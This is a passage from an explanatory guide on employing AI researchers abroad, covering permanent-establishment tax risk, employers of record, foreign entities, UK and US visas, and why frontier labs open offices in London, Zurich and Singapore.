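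Poland issues individual tax rulings, so a nonprofit that expects to keep someone in Warsaw for years could ask for one. The request should describe the university meetings and any other local work, because a ruling based on incomplete facts offers little protection.

### Countries that reject the OECD's approach

Several countries recorded objections when the OECD published the new paragraphs. Poland and the United States did not.

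| Country | Recorded position | Possible effect on a remote researcher |
|---|---|---|
| India | Rejects the conditions, including the time threshold and the commercial reason | A home in Bangalore may count as a place of business whatever the reason for working there |
| Nigeria | Treats saving office costs as a commercial reason if the activity lasts more than six months | A permanent job in Lagos carries more risk than a three-month project |
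| Israel | May count a meaningful group of employees as a commercial reason, and considers whether the work is core to the business | A researcher doing the nonprofit's main work may create a permanent establishment alone |
| Czech Republic | Reserves its position on the special criteria for homes | The ordinary rules may apply, with less protection for the employer |
| Chile | Does not accept all of the interpretations | The result is hard to predict |
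| Malaysia | Reserves the right to negotiate the percentage in each treaty | The threshold may not be 50% |

These positions show what a tax office is likely to argue, but they do not bind the countries' courts. The difference matters most for the researcher in Bangalore, because a nonprofit could reasonably conclude that it had no permanent establishment in Warsaw and still face a serious claim in India on the same facts.

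The other countries may still reach different results despite agreeing at the OECD. Vázquez cites a Danish ruling from 2024, before the new commentary, about a manager who wanted to work partly from Denmark for personal reasons. The company had no business interest in the Danish market, and paragraph 44.15 of the new commentary points to there being no permanent establishment in such a case, but the tax authorities found one because the arrangement let the company keep an important manager.

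If two countries have no tax treaty, the OECD's commentary does not directly apply. The United States has no income tax treaty with Nigeria, for example, so whether a Berkeley nonprofit owes tax on its activities there depends only on Nigerian law. National definitions of a taxable presence can be broader than those in treaties, and in this case no treaty limits them.

### Signing contracts and selling services

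A researcher can also create a permanent establishment by acting as the organisation's agent, even if their home does not count as a place of business. Under the 1974 treaty, this happens if someone in Poland has authority to conclude contracts in the nonprofit's name and regularly uses that authority. The new paragraphs on home working do not cover this rule.

Most researchers never sign contracts for their employer, but the head of a small overseas team might. The nonprofit can reduce the risk by having someone in Berkeley negotiate and approve agreements with labs, funders and suppliers. Having someone in Berkeley only sign them may not be enough, because India and Nigeria both consider that attending or taking part in negotiations can sometimes count as exercising authority to conclude a contract. If one of the four researchers in Bangalore leads the others, that person should stay out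 of contract talks until the nonprofit has taken advice.

Some treaties also create a permanent establishment when an organisation provides services in a country for long enough, even if it has no fixed place of business there. South Africa, Thailand and Vietnam, among others, reserve the right to include such a rule for services that last more than six months in any twelve-month period. The US treaty with India sets the limit at 90 days, with exceptions. These rules are a particular concern for a nonprofit that sells model evaluations and has staff abroad carry them out. A researcher who works only on the nonprofit's own projects is not obviously providing a service to anyone, although a tax office might disagree.

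### An EOR does not remove the risk

The OECD's new paragraphs apply to an "individual" who works for an organisation, and mention employees mainly as examples. Vázquez warns that an EOR's client may have a permanent establishment if it controls the researcher as an employer would, or if the EOR only handles the administration. The Warsaw arrangement fits this description, since the EOR runs the payroll and Berkeley sets the work.

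A nonprofit that hires a researcher through an employer of record (EOR) should apply the same permanent establishment test as it would to its own employee. An EOR provider's promise of "full compliance" may cover only payroll and employment law, so the nonprofit should ask whether it also covers permanent establishment and who would pay if a claim arose. Countries differ on whether the formal employer or the organisation in control matters more. Vázquez regrets that the OECD did not address these arrangements in more detail.

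Genuine contractor status can help an organisation avoid a tax presence abroad. An engineer in Lagos who has several clients and builds a tool at their own risk is running their own business from home, and the client's business is elsewhere. The 1974 treaty also protects organisations that work through independent agents acting in the ordinary course of their business. But if the tax office reclassifies a contractor as an employee, the nonprofit could face claims both that it owes unpaid employment taxes and that it has a permanent establishment.

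### What a nonprofit might owe

An organisation's exemption from US tax does not exempt it from tax in Poland. A nonprofit that only spends donations could argue that it has no business there, or that it qualifies for one of Poland's own exemptions, though its US status might not be enough to qualify. A nonprofit that charges labs for testing their models would find it harder to argue that it has no business there.

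Having no overall profit is not a complete defence either. The treaty treats a permanent establishment as earning the profits it would be expected to make if it were a separate enterprise dealing independently with the rest of the organisation. A tax office could therefore treat the Warsaw home as a small research company that sells its work to Berkeley. An independent company would normally charge more than its costs, even to a charity that makes no profit.

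For the researcher on $96,000 a year, salary and Polish employer contributions come to about $112,800. If the tax office decided that an independent company would add a 10% markup to these costs, the establishment's profit would be about $11,300, and Polish corporate tax at the standard 19% rate would be roughly $2,100 a year. The 10% is only an assumption, and the tax could be higher if the researcher's work brought in large fees from labs.

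A for-profit US company can often subtract foreign tax from its US tax bill, but a tax-exempt nonprofit usually has no US tax to subtract it from, so the full foreign tax is an extra cost.

The paperwork may well cost more than the tax. The nonprofit would probably have to register, keep separate accounts, justify its calculation and file Polish returns, perhaps for several past years. Vázquez criticises the OECD for not setting a minimum profit below which a home office would never count. An OECD official had said that countries did not want to create tiny establishments with a lot of compliance work and little tax, but the new test can still create them. Some authors Vázquez cites, however, expect the 50% threshold and the commercial-reason test to exclude most such cases. They are probably right about a lone researcher with no local ties, but not about one who meets a university group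 every week.

The tax risk from a single researcher is rarely a reason to refuse the hire, but it justifies getting advice early and reconsidering the arrangement if the nonprofit starts to build a team in the same city.

### Payroll tax and social insurance

A nonprofit can owe social insurance contributions in a country where it has no permanent establishment. The OECD's commentary does not treat social security charges as taxes on wages where they are directly connected to the benefits people will receive. So even if the nonprofit owes no profit tax in that country, it may still have payroll obligations there.

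If the Berkeley nonprofit employed the Warsaw researcher directly, without an EOR or a Polish entity, it would normally have to register with ZUS, Poland's social insurance institution. It would deduct the employee's contributions and pay the employer's share, about $16,800 a year on this salary. The employer's share is around eight times the profit tax in the example above, and it is due even if the researcher never meets anyone else in Poland.

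A foreign employer with no presence in Poland usually doesn't withhold Polish income tax, so the researcher has to pay it in monthly advances. The nonprofit should explain this before the first payday, because a researcher used to a Polish employer may assume that tax has already been deducted from their pay. If the nonprofit later acquires a permanent establishment in Poland, it may have to start withholding the tax.

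Other countries divide these duties differently. Some require any foreign employer to register for payroll, while others let the employee pay contributions on the employer's behalf. The nonprofit should find out which rule applies before it offers to employ someone directly. If it hires through an EOR instead, the EOR takes over these duties.

A Polish citizen who lives and works in Warsaw does not normally pay into US Social Security. If the nonprofit sends an American employee from Berkeley to Warsaw for no more than five years, the employee may be able to keep paying into the US system and not the Polish one, under a social security agreement between the two countries. The nonprofit needs a certificate of coverage from the US Social Security Administration to prove this to ZUS, Poland's social insurance agency. An American whom the nonprofit hires locally in Warsaw would normally pay into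 the Polish system.

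## Setting up a foreign entity

A nonprofit that sets up its own entity abroad no longer pays an EOR's monthly fee and may be able to sponsor visas, but it has to run a payroll, keep accounts and file tax returns there. Suppose the Berkeley nonprofit employs two British researchers in London through an EOR and wants the researcher from Bangalore to join them. The EOR cannot sponsor the visa, so the nonprofit considers setting up its own British entity.

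### Branch, subsidiary or sister charity

A branch needs the least paperwork at the start. According to the British government's *Register as an overseas company*, the nonprofit must send a form and £124 to Companies House, the company registry, within a month of opening for business. An organisation with no base in Britain doesn't have to register, though it may still owe corporation tax. The parent remains fully liable for what a branch does, according to *Overseas Companies in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Trethowans, so a London employee's claim could be paid from the nonprofit's funds in Berkeley.

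A parent organisation is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. Nonprofits often use a company limited by guarantee, whose members each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. The Berkeley nonprofit can be the only member and keep the power to appoint and remove the directors. GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, is an American charity with a British subsidiary of this kind, according to its job advert *General Counsel*.

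A sister charity has its own trustees, who must act in the charity's interests even when the Berkeley nonprofit disagrees. It can offer British donors tax relief, but the charity regulator must first accept its purposes. Its independence would also probably prevent it from transferring staff to the United States on L-1 visas. A subsidiary suits most small research nonprofits better, unless they have British donors ready to give.

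### Getting a British company running

Incorporation costs £100 online, or £156 for same-day service, according to Companies House (2026). The company needs a registered address in Britain and at least one director who is a person rather than a company. Directors can live abroad, but they have to verify their identity. Having a director in Britain makes it easier to open a bank account and get any visa licence.

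Opening a bank account can take longer than registering the company, because the bank will want to know who controls the company and where its money comes from. If the nonprofit wants to sponsor visas, it should apply to an ordinary bank, because an account with an electronic money company may not qualify. The Home Office's *Appendix A* (2026) normally requires an organisation that has operated in Britain for less than eighteen months to send a statement from a bank or building society that both of Britain's main financial regulators supervise.

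Before the first payday, the company registers with HMRC as an employer. It also has to set up a workplace pension and buy employers' liability insurance, which covers claims by staff who are made ill or injured by their work. The two London researchers then sign new contracts with the company. The nonprofit should agree in writing to count their time with the EOR towards notice and other rights.

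The London company also needs an agreement with the Berkeley organization. Usually, Berkeley pays London's costs plus a small margin, and London does the research and assigns the results to Berkeley. The margin reflects what an independent company would charge, though Britain exempts many small groups from its detailed rules on pricing between related companies. The agreement should also settle who approves publications and who sets the London researchers' priorities.

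Every year the company files accounts, a corporation tax return and a statement confirming its directors and members. Filing the statement costs £50. Preparing the accounts costs far more, and the company may need an audit if it and its parent together exceed the size limits for a small company.

GovAI offered $150,000 to $210,000 for a lawyer whose duties include filings and audits in both countries, visas, and tracking the terms on which its two entities deal with each other. GovAI processes dozens of visas a year and usually has five to ten legal projects under way. A nonprofit with three people in London would have only a fraction of that work, but someone in Berkeley would still have to do it.

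### Singapore's version

Singapore also has companies limited by guarantee, and FAR.AI employs its staff there through one. Such a company must have a local company secretary and at least one director who ordinarily lives in Singapore. A nonprofit that knows nobody in Singapore can pay a firm to supply the director, but that person takes on real legal duties and will probably want protection against claims.

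In Singapore, a company limited by guarantee generally can't use the audit exemption for small private companies, because the law treats it as a public company. To get charity status, it needs at least three board members, two of them Singapore citizens or permanent residents. These rules make an entity for two or three people harder to justify in Singapore than in London.

For most citizens and permanent residents under 55, the employer makes pension contributions of 17% of pay up to a monthly ceiling. It contributes nothing for foreigners on work passes. A nonprofit should therefore budget for each planned hire separately instead of multiplying one salary by the size of the team.

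### What a US charity must do with money it sends abroad

A US public charity may spend money abroad if it keeps control of the money and uses it for its charitable purposes. The Berkeley board should approve the London entity's budget, specify the research it is paying for, review the entity's accounts regularly and keep the right to stop payments. It should also check that neither the recipients nor the bank is subject to US sanctions.

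An American donor who earmarks a gift for the London company may lose the tax deduction if Berkeley merely passes the money on. The IRS accepts the deduction when the American charity controls a foreign subsidiary and uses it to carry out its own programme. If the London entity is a sister charity instead, Berkeley should decide on each grant itself and be free to refuse.

A private foundation has stricter duties. Before it makes a grant to a foreign organisation, it generally has to either establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity or follow a set procedure for checking the recipient, supervising the spending and reporting to the IRS. A small foundation may prefer to fund the Berkeley nonprofit and let it run the London company.

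A US charity must complete Schedule F of its annual return if its revenue or expenses from activities abroad exceed $10,000, which a single salary would do. It also lists related organisations on Schedule R, and may have to file Form 5471 for a foreign company it controls or Form 8858 for a foreign branch. The penalty for missing either form starts at $10,000, which is more than Deel charges for one employee for a year. The charity must also report the foreign accounts it controls or can sign for to the US Treasury if they hold more than $10,000 in total at any point in the year.

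### When an entity costs less than an EOR

An EOR's charges rise with every person it employs, while most of an entity's costs stay the same. Salaries, employer contributions and compulsory benefits are roughly equal under both arrangements, so the comparison can leave them out. For N employees, the yearly costs are:

- EOR: 12 × f × N
- Entity: F + S/T + 12 × p × N

Here f is the EOR's monthly fee per person, F the entity's yearly running cost, S its set-up cost, T the number of years the nonprofit uses it, and p its monthly payroll cost per person. The entity is cheaper when

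N > (F + S/T) / (12 × (f − p)).

If the entity costs $10,000 to set up and $20,000 a year to run, and the nonprofit uses it for five years, its fixed cost is $22,000 a year. With payroll at $50 per person per month and an EOR fee of $600, the entity saves $6,600 per person per year. The threshold is 22,000 / 6,600, or 3.3, so the entity becomes cheaper at four people. The result is the same with Deel's actual fee of $599.

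The official British fees barely affect the result, since they come to £711 at the start and £50 a year even with a visa licence. Nearly all of the $20,000 pays for accountants, insurance and staff time, so a nonprofit should get quotes for these before relying on the formula. Without those costs, the entity would be cheaper even for one person. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from Deel's fee.

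| Change | Threshold | Entity cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 4 people |
| EOR charges $199, the lowest fee Gloroots advertises | 12.3 | 13 people |
| EOR also keeps the $193 monthly currency margin from the Warsaw example | 2.5 | 3 people |
| Entity also needs a tenth of a lawyer's time, at $180,000 a year | 6.1 | 7 people |
| Entity pays $95 per person per month in profit tax | 4.0 | 5 people |
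| Nonprofit closes the entity after one year, at a cost of $5,000 | 5.3 | 6 people |

The lawyer's salary is the middle of GovAI's range. The profit tax is what the entity would owe if Berkeley paid it a 5% margin on staff costs of $120,000 per person and Britain taxed the profit at 19%.

The EOR's fee makes the largest difference, so a nonprofit with eight people abroad should try to negotiate a lower one before registering a company. It should also compare the threshold with its average headcount over the whole period. A nonprofit that hires one person a year for five years ends with five employees but averages three, which is below the basic threshold.

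With two employees, an entity would cost about $8,800 a year more than the EOR. The nonprofit could reasonably pay that for the chance to sponsor the researcher from Bangalore, but only if it can get a licence.

### Sponsoring visas in Britain

The company needs a Home Office licence before it can sponsor anyone, and it first has to choose people to manage that licence. Under the Home Office's *Workers and Temporary Workers* (2026), the most senior person responsible for recruiting sponsored workers must take overall responsibility for the licence and must normally be based in Britain. The company also needs an employee or director with a permanent right to live in Britain to operate the online system. One person can do both jobs. The permanent-residence rule has an exception if the person with overall responsibility has one of certain visas, such as a Global Talent visa.

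The online form takes about half an hour, but the evidence takes longer to collect. Most applicants send at least four documents, which are due within five working days of submitting the form. If a mandatory document is missing, the Home Office rejects the application and refunds the fee. If it refuses the application, it keeps the fee, and the company may have to wait six months to try again.

The licence costs £611 for a small or charitable sponsor and £1,682 for a larger one. Most decisions take less than eight weeks, and a limited number of applicants can pay £750 for a decision within ten working days, according to the government's *UK visa sponsorship for employers*. The company then assigns the researcher a certificate of sponsorship, which costs £525 according to *Certificates of sponsorship*. The certificate is an electronic record of the job, and the researcher uses it to apply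 for the visa.

Employers usually pay a skills charge too, but *UK visa sponsorship for employers* lists several research occupations as exempt. To sponsor an exempt researcher, a small company would pay £1,136 for the licence and certificate. For a software engineer on a three-year visa, the skills charge would add £1,440. The company has to pay these costs itself, and the Home Office can revoke its licence if it tries to recover them from the worker. The visa fee and health surcharge are extra, and the employer can offer to cover them.

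The biggest obstacle for a research subsidiary is showing that it operates in Britain. In May 2026 the Home Office defined this, for nonprofits, as including providing a service to clients, customers or service users. It also gave two examples of companies that would probably fail this test: one that has no outside customers and gets most of its money from a related company or private investors, and one that has contracts and invoices, but mainly with organisations under the same ownership or control. A London company that does research only for its Berkeley parent, with the parent's money, resembles both.

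The law firm Lewis Silkin reads the examples as aimed at people who set up flimsy companies to sponsor themselves. That seems right, and a real research team is a different case, but the wording is broad enough to cover one. Another law firm, Irwin Mitchell, describes the new interpretation as narrow in *Being ‘Open for Business’ and Sponsor Licence applications* (2026). The company should therefore collect evidence of work for people outside its group, such as a grant from a British funder, model tests for a government body or a training programme for researchers. Publishing papers might count as a service, but the company shouldn't rely on that alone.

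The Home Office may also refuse a licence to a company that it suspects exists mainly to bring in someone who could not otherwise work in Britain. A nonprofit that registers a London company solely because one researcher cannot get to Berkeley comes close to fitting this description. It has a much better case if it moves its two British researchers onto the company's payroll and starts work with a British partner before applying. Getting the Bangalore researcher to London could then take six months or more from incorporation, even though the licence decision takes less than two months.

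Britain has a separate visa, the UK Expansion Worker, for staff sent by an overseas employer to open its first British branch or subsidiary. The employer must not yet be trading in Britain. It can get up to ten certificates of sponsorship, and it normally has two years to start trading and apply to sponsor people on another route. Once the application is complete, an applicant abroad usually gets a decision within three weeks, according to *UK Expansion Worker visa (Global Business Mobility)*.

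This visa is for people who already work for the overseas organisation. According to *Documents you need to apply*, an applicant who earns less than £73,900 a year may have to prove that their employer has paid them abroad for at least twelve months. A researcher whose payslips come from an employer of record would have trouble proving this. The visa would work better for a manager from Berkeley who moves to London to set up the office.

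### Moving staff to the United States on an L-1 visa

The L-1 visa, for transfers from a related entity abroad, has no yearly cap or lottery, and the $100,000 payment does not apply to it. The researcher must have worked abroad full time for one continuous year within the three years before the petition, under USCIS's *Satisfying the L-1 1-Year Foreign Employment Requirement* (2018).

Short business trips to the United States do not restart the year, but the days spent there do not count towards it. If the researcher joins the London company on 1 March 2027 and spends 30 days at meetings in Berkeley, the nonprofit can petition at the end of March 2028. If a researcher came to the United States as a student and took a job there, the time in that job would not count towards the year.

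The work in both countries must be managerial or executive, or require specialised knowledge. US regulations define specialised knowledge as special knowledge of the organisation's products, research, techniques or other interests and their application in international markets, or advanced knowledge of its processes. Skill in machine learning is not enough by itself. A researcher has a reasonable case if they developed the nonprofit's private methods for testing models, but a weak one if they ran experiments with public tools. The qualifying year abroad must also have involved such knowledge, so USCIS might question whether a new recruit's first months of training count.

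Specialised-knowledge staff who will mainly work at another organisation's site must meet an additional test. Under the State Department's *Intracompany Transferees* (2024), their employer must continue to control and supervise them, and the work must require their specialised knowledge. A nonprofit that transferred a researcher to Berkeley and then placed them inside a frontier lab would have to meet this test, and would fail it if it were only supplying an extra engineer for the lab to manage.

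Approval initially lasts up to three years. Specialised-knowledge staff can stay for five years in total and managers for seven, including any time on an H visa. Large companies can get one approval covering many transfers, but the State Department excludes small and nonprofit organisations from this, so they must petition for each person.

Nonprofits can use the L-1 visa, but in the Department of Justice's *Matter of Church Scientology International* (1988), the immigration commissioner required the same proof of ownership and control from them as from a business. The American church set doctrine for a church in Sydney and approved staff transfers between them. But local members or trustees chose the Sydney board, and the American church owned none of the Sydney church's assets. The commissioner compared the relationship to a franchise and refused the petition.

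A sister charity with an independent board would probably fail for the same reason. Sharing some directors is also weak evidence of control. In an appeal reproduced in MeritDraft's *dismissed L-1A*, an organisation lost after claiming control through two shared directors without supporting documents. The law firm Klasko discusses three nonprofit cases, including the Scientology one, and the organisation lost in each. A nonprofit that wants to use the L-1 should make itself the sole member of its foreign company. The company's constitution should let the nonprofit appoint and remove directors, control the budget and decide what happens to the assets. A branch avoids most of this problem because it is the same legal organisation as the nonprofit.

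Time employed through an EOR almost certainly does not count towards the year. A USCIS memo posted by AILA requires a qualifying relationship between the petitioner and the worker's foreign employer, which a nonprofit and an independent EOR don't have. A lawyer could argue that the nonprofit was the real employer because it directed the work, but that would contradict the EOR contract. The nonprofit would also still have to meet the requirement that a qualifying organisation do business in the United States and at least one other country. Neither memo mentions EORs, so this is an inference, but a nonprofit should plan on the year starting when its own entity hires the researcher.

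While the $100,000 H-1B payment remains suspended, the L-1 is mainly a fallback for a cap-exempt nonprofit. It is more useful to a lab, which otherwise depends on the H-1B lottery.

### Closing an entity, and opening one too early

A nonprofit that closes its British company has to give staff notice and any redundancy pay, settle its taxes and close the payroll. Once the company has not traded for three months, the directors can apply to strike it off the register, which costs £13 online. Any property it still owns when it dissolves, including copyright in code, normally passes to the Crown, so the nonprofit should transfer the research to Berkeley before the company dissolves. Restoring a company to the register costs at least £341 in fees.

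Closing the company is hardest on people with visas. A researcher it sponsored would have to find another sponsor or a different visa, often within about two months. Someone who has transferred to Berkeley could also be affected, because the organisation must keep doing business abroad throughout an L-1 employee's stay. If the London company is its only foreign entity, the nonprofit should move that person to another visa before closing it.

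Suppose the nonprofit registers a company because it expects to hire six people, but hires only one and closes the company after two years. On the earlier assumptions, it spends $10,000 on set-up, $40,000 on running costs, $1,200 on payroll and $5,000 on closure. An EOR would have charged about $14,400, so registering too early costs the nonprofit nearly $42,000 extra, plus staff time.

Registering an entity too late usually costs less than registering too early. A nonprofit that keeps six people with an EOR for an extra year pays about $17,500 more than it would with an established entity. A nonprofit should normally use an EOR until it has hired enough people to pass the threshold, and register earlier only if it needs to sponsor a particular person or start the year of employment abroad required for an L-1 visa.

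## Why frontier labs open overseas offices

A frontier lab that can't get a researcher an H-1B visa through the lottery may not need an EOR or a new foreign entity, because it may already have an office in London, Zurich or Singapore. Labs open most of their overseas offices to be near customers, and they do research abroad mainly in cities where many AI researchers already live. The American labs opened most of these offices in years when US work visas were hard to get, but the evidence mostly favours these explanations over visas. Visas probably affect who works in an office more than whether a lab opens it.

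### Research in London and Zurich

London became a centre for AI research largely because of DeepMind, which three founders started there in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, so its California offices are overseas offices. It employs about 2,000 people in Britain, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*.

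OpenAI opened its London office in 2023. In early 2026 it had about 30 researchers there and announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. That spring it had around 200 people in the city, working in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. So only about one in seven was a researcher. OpenAI has secured a building in King's Cross with room for 544 people and expects to open it in 2027.

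Anthropic's London office also opened in 2023, according to AI Directory. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the office had more than 200 staff, including 60 AI researchers, and that Anthropic was taking a new building with room for 800. About 30% of the staff were researchers, twice OpenAI's share, although the two companies may count researchers differently.

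The labs' offices in Zurich are much smaller and do mostly research. Anthropic opened one in early 2025 under Neil Houlsby, a former Google DeepMind researcher. In November 2026, about 20 people said on LinkedIn that they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and roughly half had joined in the previous six months, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). The real number may be higher, because not everyone lists their job on LinkedIn.

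Anthropic may be planning a far bigger team. The Zurich newspaper Tages-Anzeiger reported that month that Anthropic had rented about 2,500 square metres in a former post office, enough for roughly 150 desks. The space should be ready in the first half of 2027. Anthropic declined to comment, according to an update to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025), and the letting agent has not named the tenant.

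OpenAI set up a Zurich office in late 2024 around three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind. Meta hired all three away the following year.

### Offices for customers and governments

Most of the other offices have a commercial purpose. Anthropic (2025) announced offices in Paris and Munich that November and described them as hubs for commercial growth, policy work and partnerships. It already had European offices in London, Dublin and Zurich, and listed Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru among its recent openings. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a sixth European office, in Milan, to work with Italian companies and developers.

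In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and adoption. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave no headcount. OpenAI had announced a Singapore laboratory in May, with about $235 million and roughly 200 roles. OpenAI calls it an applied AI lab, a term that usually means using existing models more than developing new ones.

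OpenAI also has its European headquarters in Dublin and an office in Tokyo, which it opened in 2024.

| City | Lab | Date | Main work | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Google DeepMind | Founded 2010 | Research | About 2,000 staff in Britain |
| London | OpenAI | 2023 | Research and commercial | About 200 staff, 30 of them researchers; room for 544 from 2027 |
| London | Anthropic | 2023 | Research and commercial | More than 200 staff, 60 of them researchers; new building for 800 |
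| Zurich | Anthropic | Early 2025 | Research | About 20 AI developers on LinkedIn; reported lease for 150 desks |
| Paris and Munich | Anthropic | Announced November 2025 | Commercial, policy and partnerships | Not published |
| Milan | Anthropic | Announced May 2026 | Companies and developers | Not published |
| Singapore | OpenAI | Announced May 2026 | Applied AI | About 200 planned roles |
| Singapore | Anthropic | October 2026 | Customers and government | Not published |

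An office that mainly does sales may still hire researchers. Anthropic says its European workforce will cover everything from research and engineering to sales, so it may hire an occasional researcher in Paris or Munich. But a researcher in a sales office might have no colleagues nearby who do the same work, and so have some of the same problems as someone working from home.

### Where the safety work is

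London is the most promising of these cities for a safety researcher. Google DeepMind has much of its safety and alignment team there. OpenAI has said its London researchers will be responsible for parts of frontier model development, including evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves) and alignment (trying to make it act as its developers intend).

Anthropic has researchers and policy staff in London. According to its announcement of a partnership with the British government, it also works with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for risks, on evaluating its models and their safeguards. The institute and nonprofits such as Apollo Research also hire researchers in London, so someone who moves there for one employer has other possible employers in the city.

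Anthropic's Zurich team develops and improves Claude models, according to Houlsby in Ticinonews' *Anthropic investe a Zurigo?* (2026). That could include safety work, but a candidate should ask about the particular team.

The Singapore agreement covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and responses to incidents. Anthropic could carry these out with visiting staff, so the agreement doesn't show that the company will employ safety researchers in Singapore.

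### Attendance, remote work and visas

The labs generally expect staff to come to an office. In its standard job advert in 2025, Anthropic asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices, and more for some roles. OpenAI usually specified three days a week in its adverts and offered help with relocation. These rules differ between jobs and can change, so the advert for a particular post is a more reliable guide.

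A Polish researcher in Warsaw could perhaps satisfy a 25% rule by spending one week a month in Zurich, if the team agreed. London would be harder, because a Polish citizen needs a visa to work there but not in Zurich. A three-day rule would require the researcher to move to one of the two cities. The researcher in Bangalore would need a work visa for either city, and even occasional attendance could be a problem.

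Anthropic also said in its 2025 adverts that it sponsored visas and retained an immigration lawyer, but could not obtain a visa for every role and candidate. That limit applies to its overseas offices as well as to San Francisco. A lab with a British entity and a sponsor licence can bring an Indian researcher to London, which an EOR cannot do, but it still needs an eligible job there and a manager who wants to fill it.

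The number of jobs in a candidate's field matters more to them than the number of cities where a lab has offices. A lab with offices in six European countries may have jobs for an interpretability researcher only in London and Zurich. A nonprofit that employs people through an EOR may be the only organisation willing to hire that researcher in their home country.

### The reasons the labs give

Anthropic mostly attributes its European expansion to customer demand. When it announced more than 100 new European jobs in 2025, mainly in Dublin and London, its new head for the region, Guillaume Princen, said they would support a growing customer base. By November, its annualised revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, its number of large business accounts there had grown more than tenfold, and its staff there had tripled.

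These figures are enough to explain the offices in Paris, Munich and Milan. A company that sells to BMW and Generali needs people who speak German and Italian, understand local rules and can visit the customer, and it would need them even if every foreign researcher could get an American visa.

Demand explains the research offices less well, because a researcher in San Francisco can train a model for German customers. OpenAI said it was expanding research in London because of the supply of talented people in machine learning and the sciences, the universities, and a culture of work across disciplines. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, gave both kinds of reason. According to Capital Brief's *Announces major UK expansion amid Mythos testing*, she cited Britain's ambitious companies, its institutions' understanding of AI safety, and its AI talent.

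The property market also fits this account. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). Mike Wiseman of the developer British Land told CNBC that it was "all about talent". A landlord has an interest in saying so, but companies that only wanted cheap office space would be unlikely to cluster in King's Cross.

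### Hiring people who don't want to move

A lab that opens an office for local talent may expect to find good candidates in the city over many years, or it may want particular people who already live there and don't intend to leave. Labs seem to have chosen Zurich for the second reason. Google has a large engineering office there, and Anthropic and OpenAI both started their Zurich offices around former Google DeepMind researchers.

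A senior researcher with a long publication record is a strong candidate for the O-1, which has no lottery. So if Anthropic wanted Houlsby in San Francisco, the H-1B cap probably didn't stop it. Family, schools or liking Zurich would be more ordinary reasons to stay. Neither lab has to know in advance how many others will follow, because a small office costs little compared with the value of the people the lab is trying to hire.

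Pay in Zurich suggests that these researchers have other choices. Anthropic was offering up to 680,000 Swiss francs a year there in November 2026, according to *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026). If the office mainly hired people who couldn't get into the United States, Anthropic would have less reason to pay so much. The people it wants can also work for Google, Apple or Meta without leaving the city, and Apple and Meta have recently taken more office space there.

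The competition also leads labs to open offices in the same cities. Once several labs are in London, a researcher there can change employer without selling a house or applying for a new kind of visa. This makes the city more attractive to researchers, and then to other labs. It also makes it easier for a lab to lose staff, as OpenAI found in Zurich.

### Governments that want the labs

Governments have also courted the labs. British officials pushed to attract Anthropic after its tensions with the US government, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. The science and technology secretary, Liz Kendall, welcomed OpenAI's decision to expand its London research. In Singapore, a minister attended the signing of Anthropic's agreement.

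This attention may affect how fast an office grows, but it came too late to explain why Anthropic or OpenAI first went to London. Nor did it stop OpenAI from pausing its main data centre project in Britain in spring 2026 because of energy costs and regulation, a week before announcing the new London building. Government enthusiasm should have favoured both projects, so OpenAI seems to have given more weight to the people it could hire for the office and the running costs of the data centre.

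Singapore offers somewhat better evidence of government influence, because the state is both a partner and a customer of Anthropic. More than 1,500 engineers at its technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool. But Anthropic also has large private customers in the country, so the government's influence is hard to separate from Anthropic's interest in sales.

### What points towards visas, and what points away

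The labs don't mention US visas in their stated reasons for opening these offices, but this is only weak evidence that visas played no part. A lab asking a host government for help would rather praise the country's universities than call it a second choice, and a lab that depends on American officials for contracts and permits may not want to criticise US immigration policy in public.

Companies sometimes admit that they open offices abroad because of immigration rules. When Microsoft opened a development centre in Canada in 2007, it openly linked the decision to US immigration problems. In a 2019 survey by the immigration company Envoy, 38% of firms were considering expanding in Canada because its immigration policy was more favourable. A lab that opened an office for the same reason would have a precedent for saying so.

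Anthropic and OpenAI cannot have opened their London and Zurich offices because of the $100,000 H-1B payment, which began in September 2025. They were in London in 2023 and in Zurich by early 2025. They could still have been reacting to the H-1B cap, which had been tight for two decades. The payment may have influenced their large London expansions, which they announced in spring 2026, when employers still had to pay it for many hires from abroad.

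The lottery is a more serious obstacle than the payment, because a lab can improve a candidate's odds by offering a higher salary but cannot guarantee a place. The payment alone would be a weak reason for a frontier lab to expand in London, since labs pay some researchers several times that amount every year.

The choice of cities also fits poorly with a plan to get around American visas. Canada would be the natural place, since it is close to California and has long attracted companies whose staff can't enter the United States. Yet none of the twelve offices that Anthropic had or was planning in November 2025 was in Canada. Zurich fits especially poorly, because Switzerland caps the work permits it gives each year to people from outside the EU and its associated countries. An office there is much more useful for hiring Europeans, or people who already have Swiss permits, than for placing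 researchers from India and China.

The visa explanation is more plausible for London, because Britain's main work visa has no lottery. A lab that already wanted to hire there could reasonably count the lack of a lottery as another advantage.

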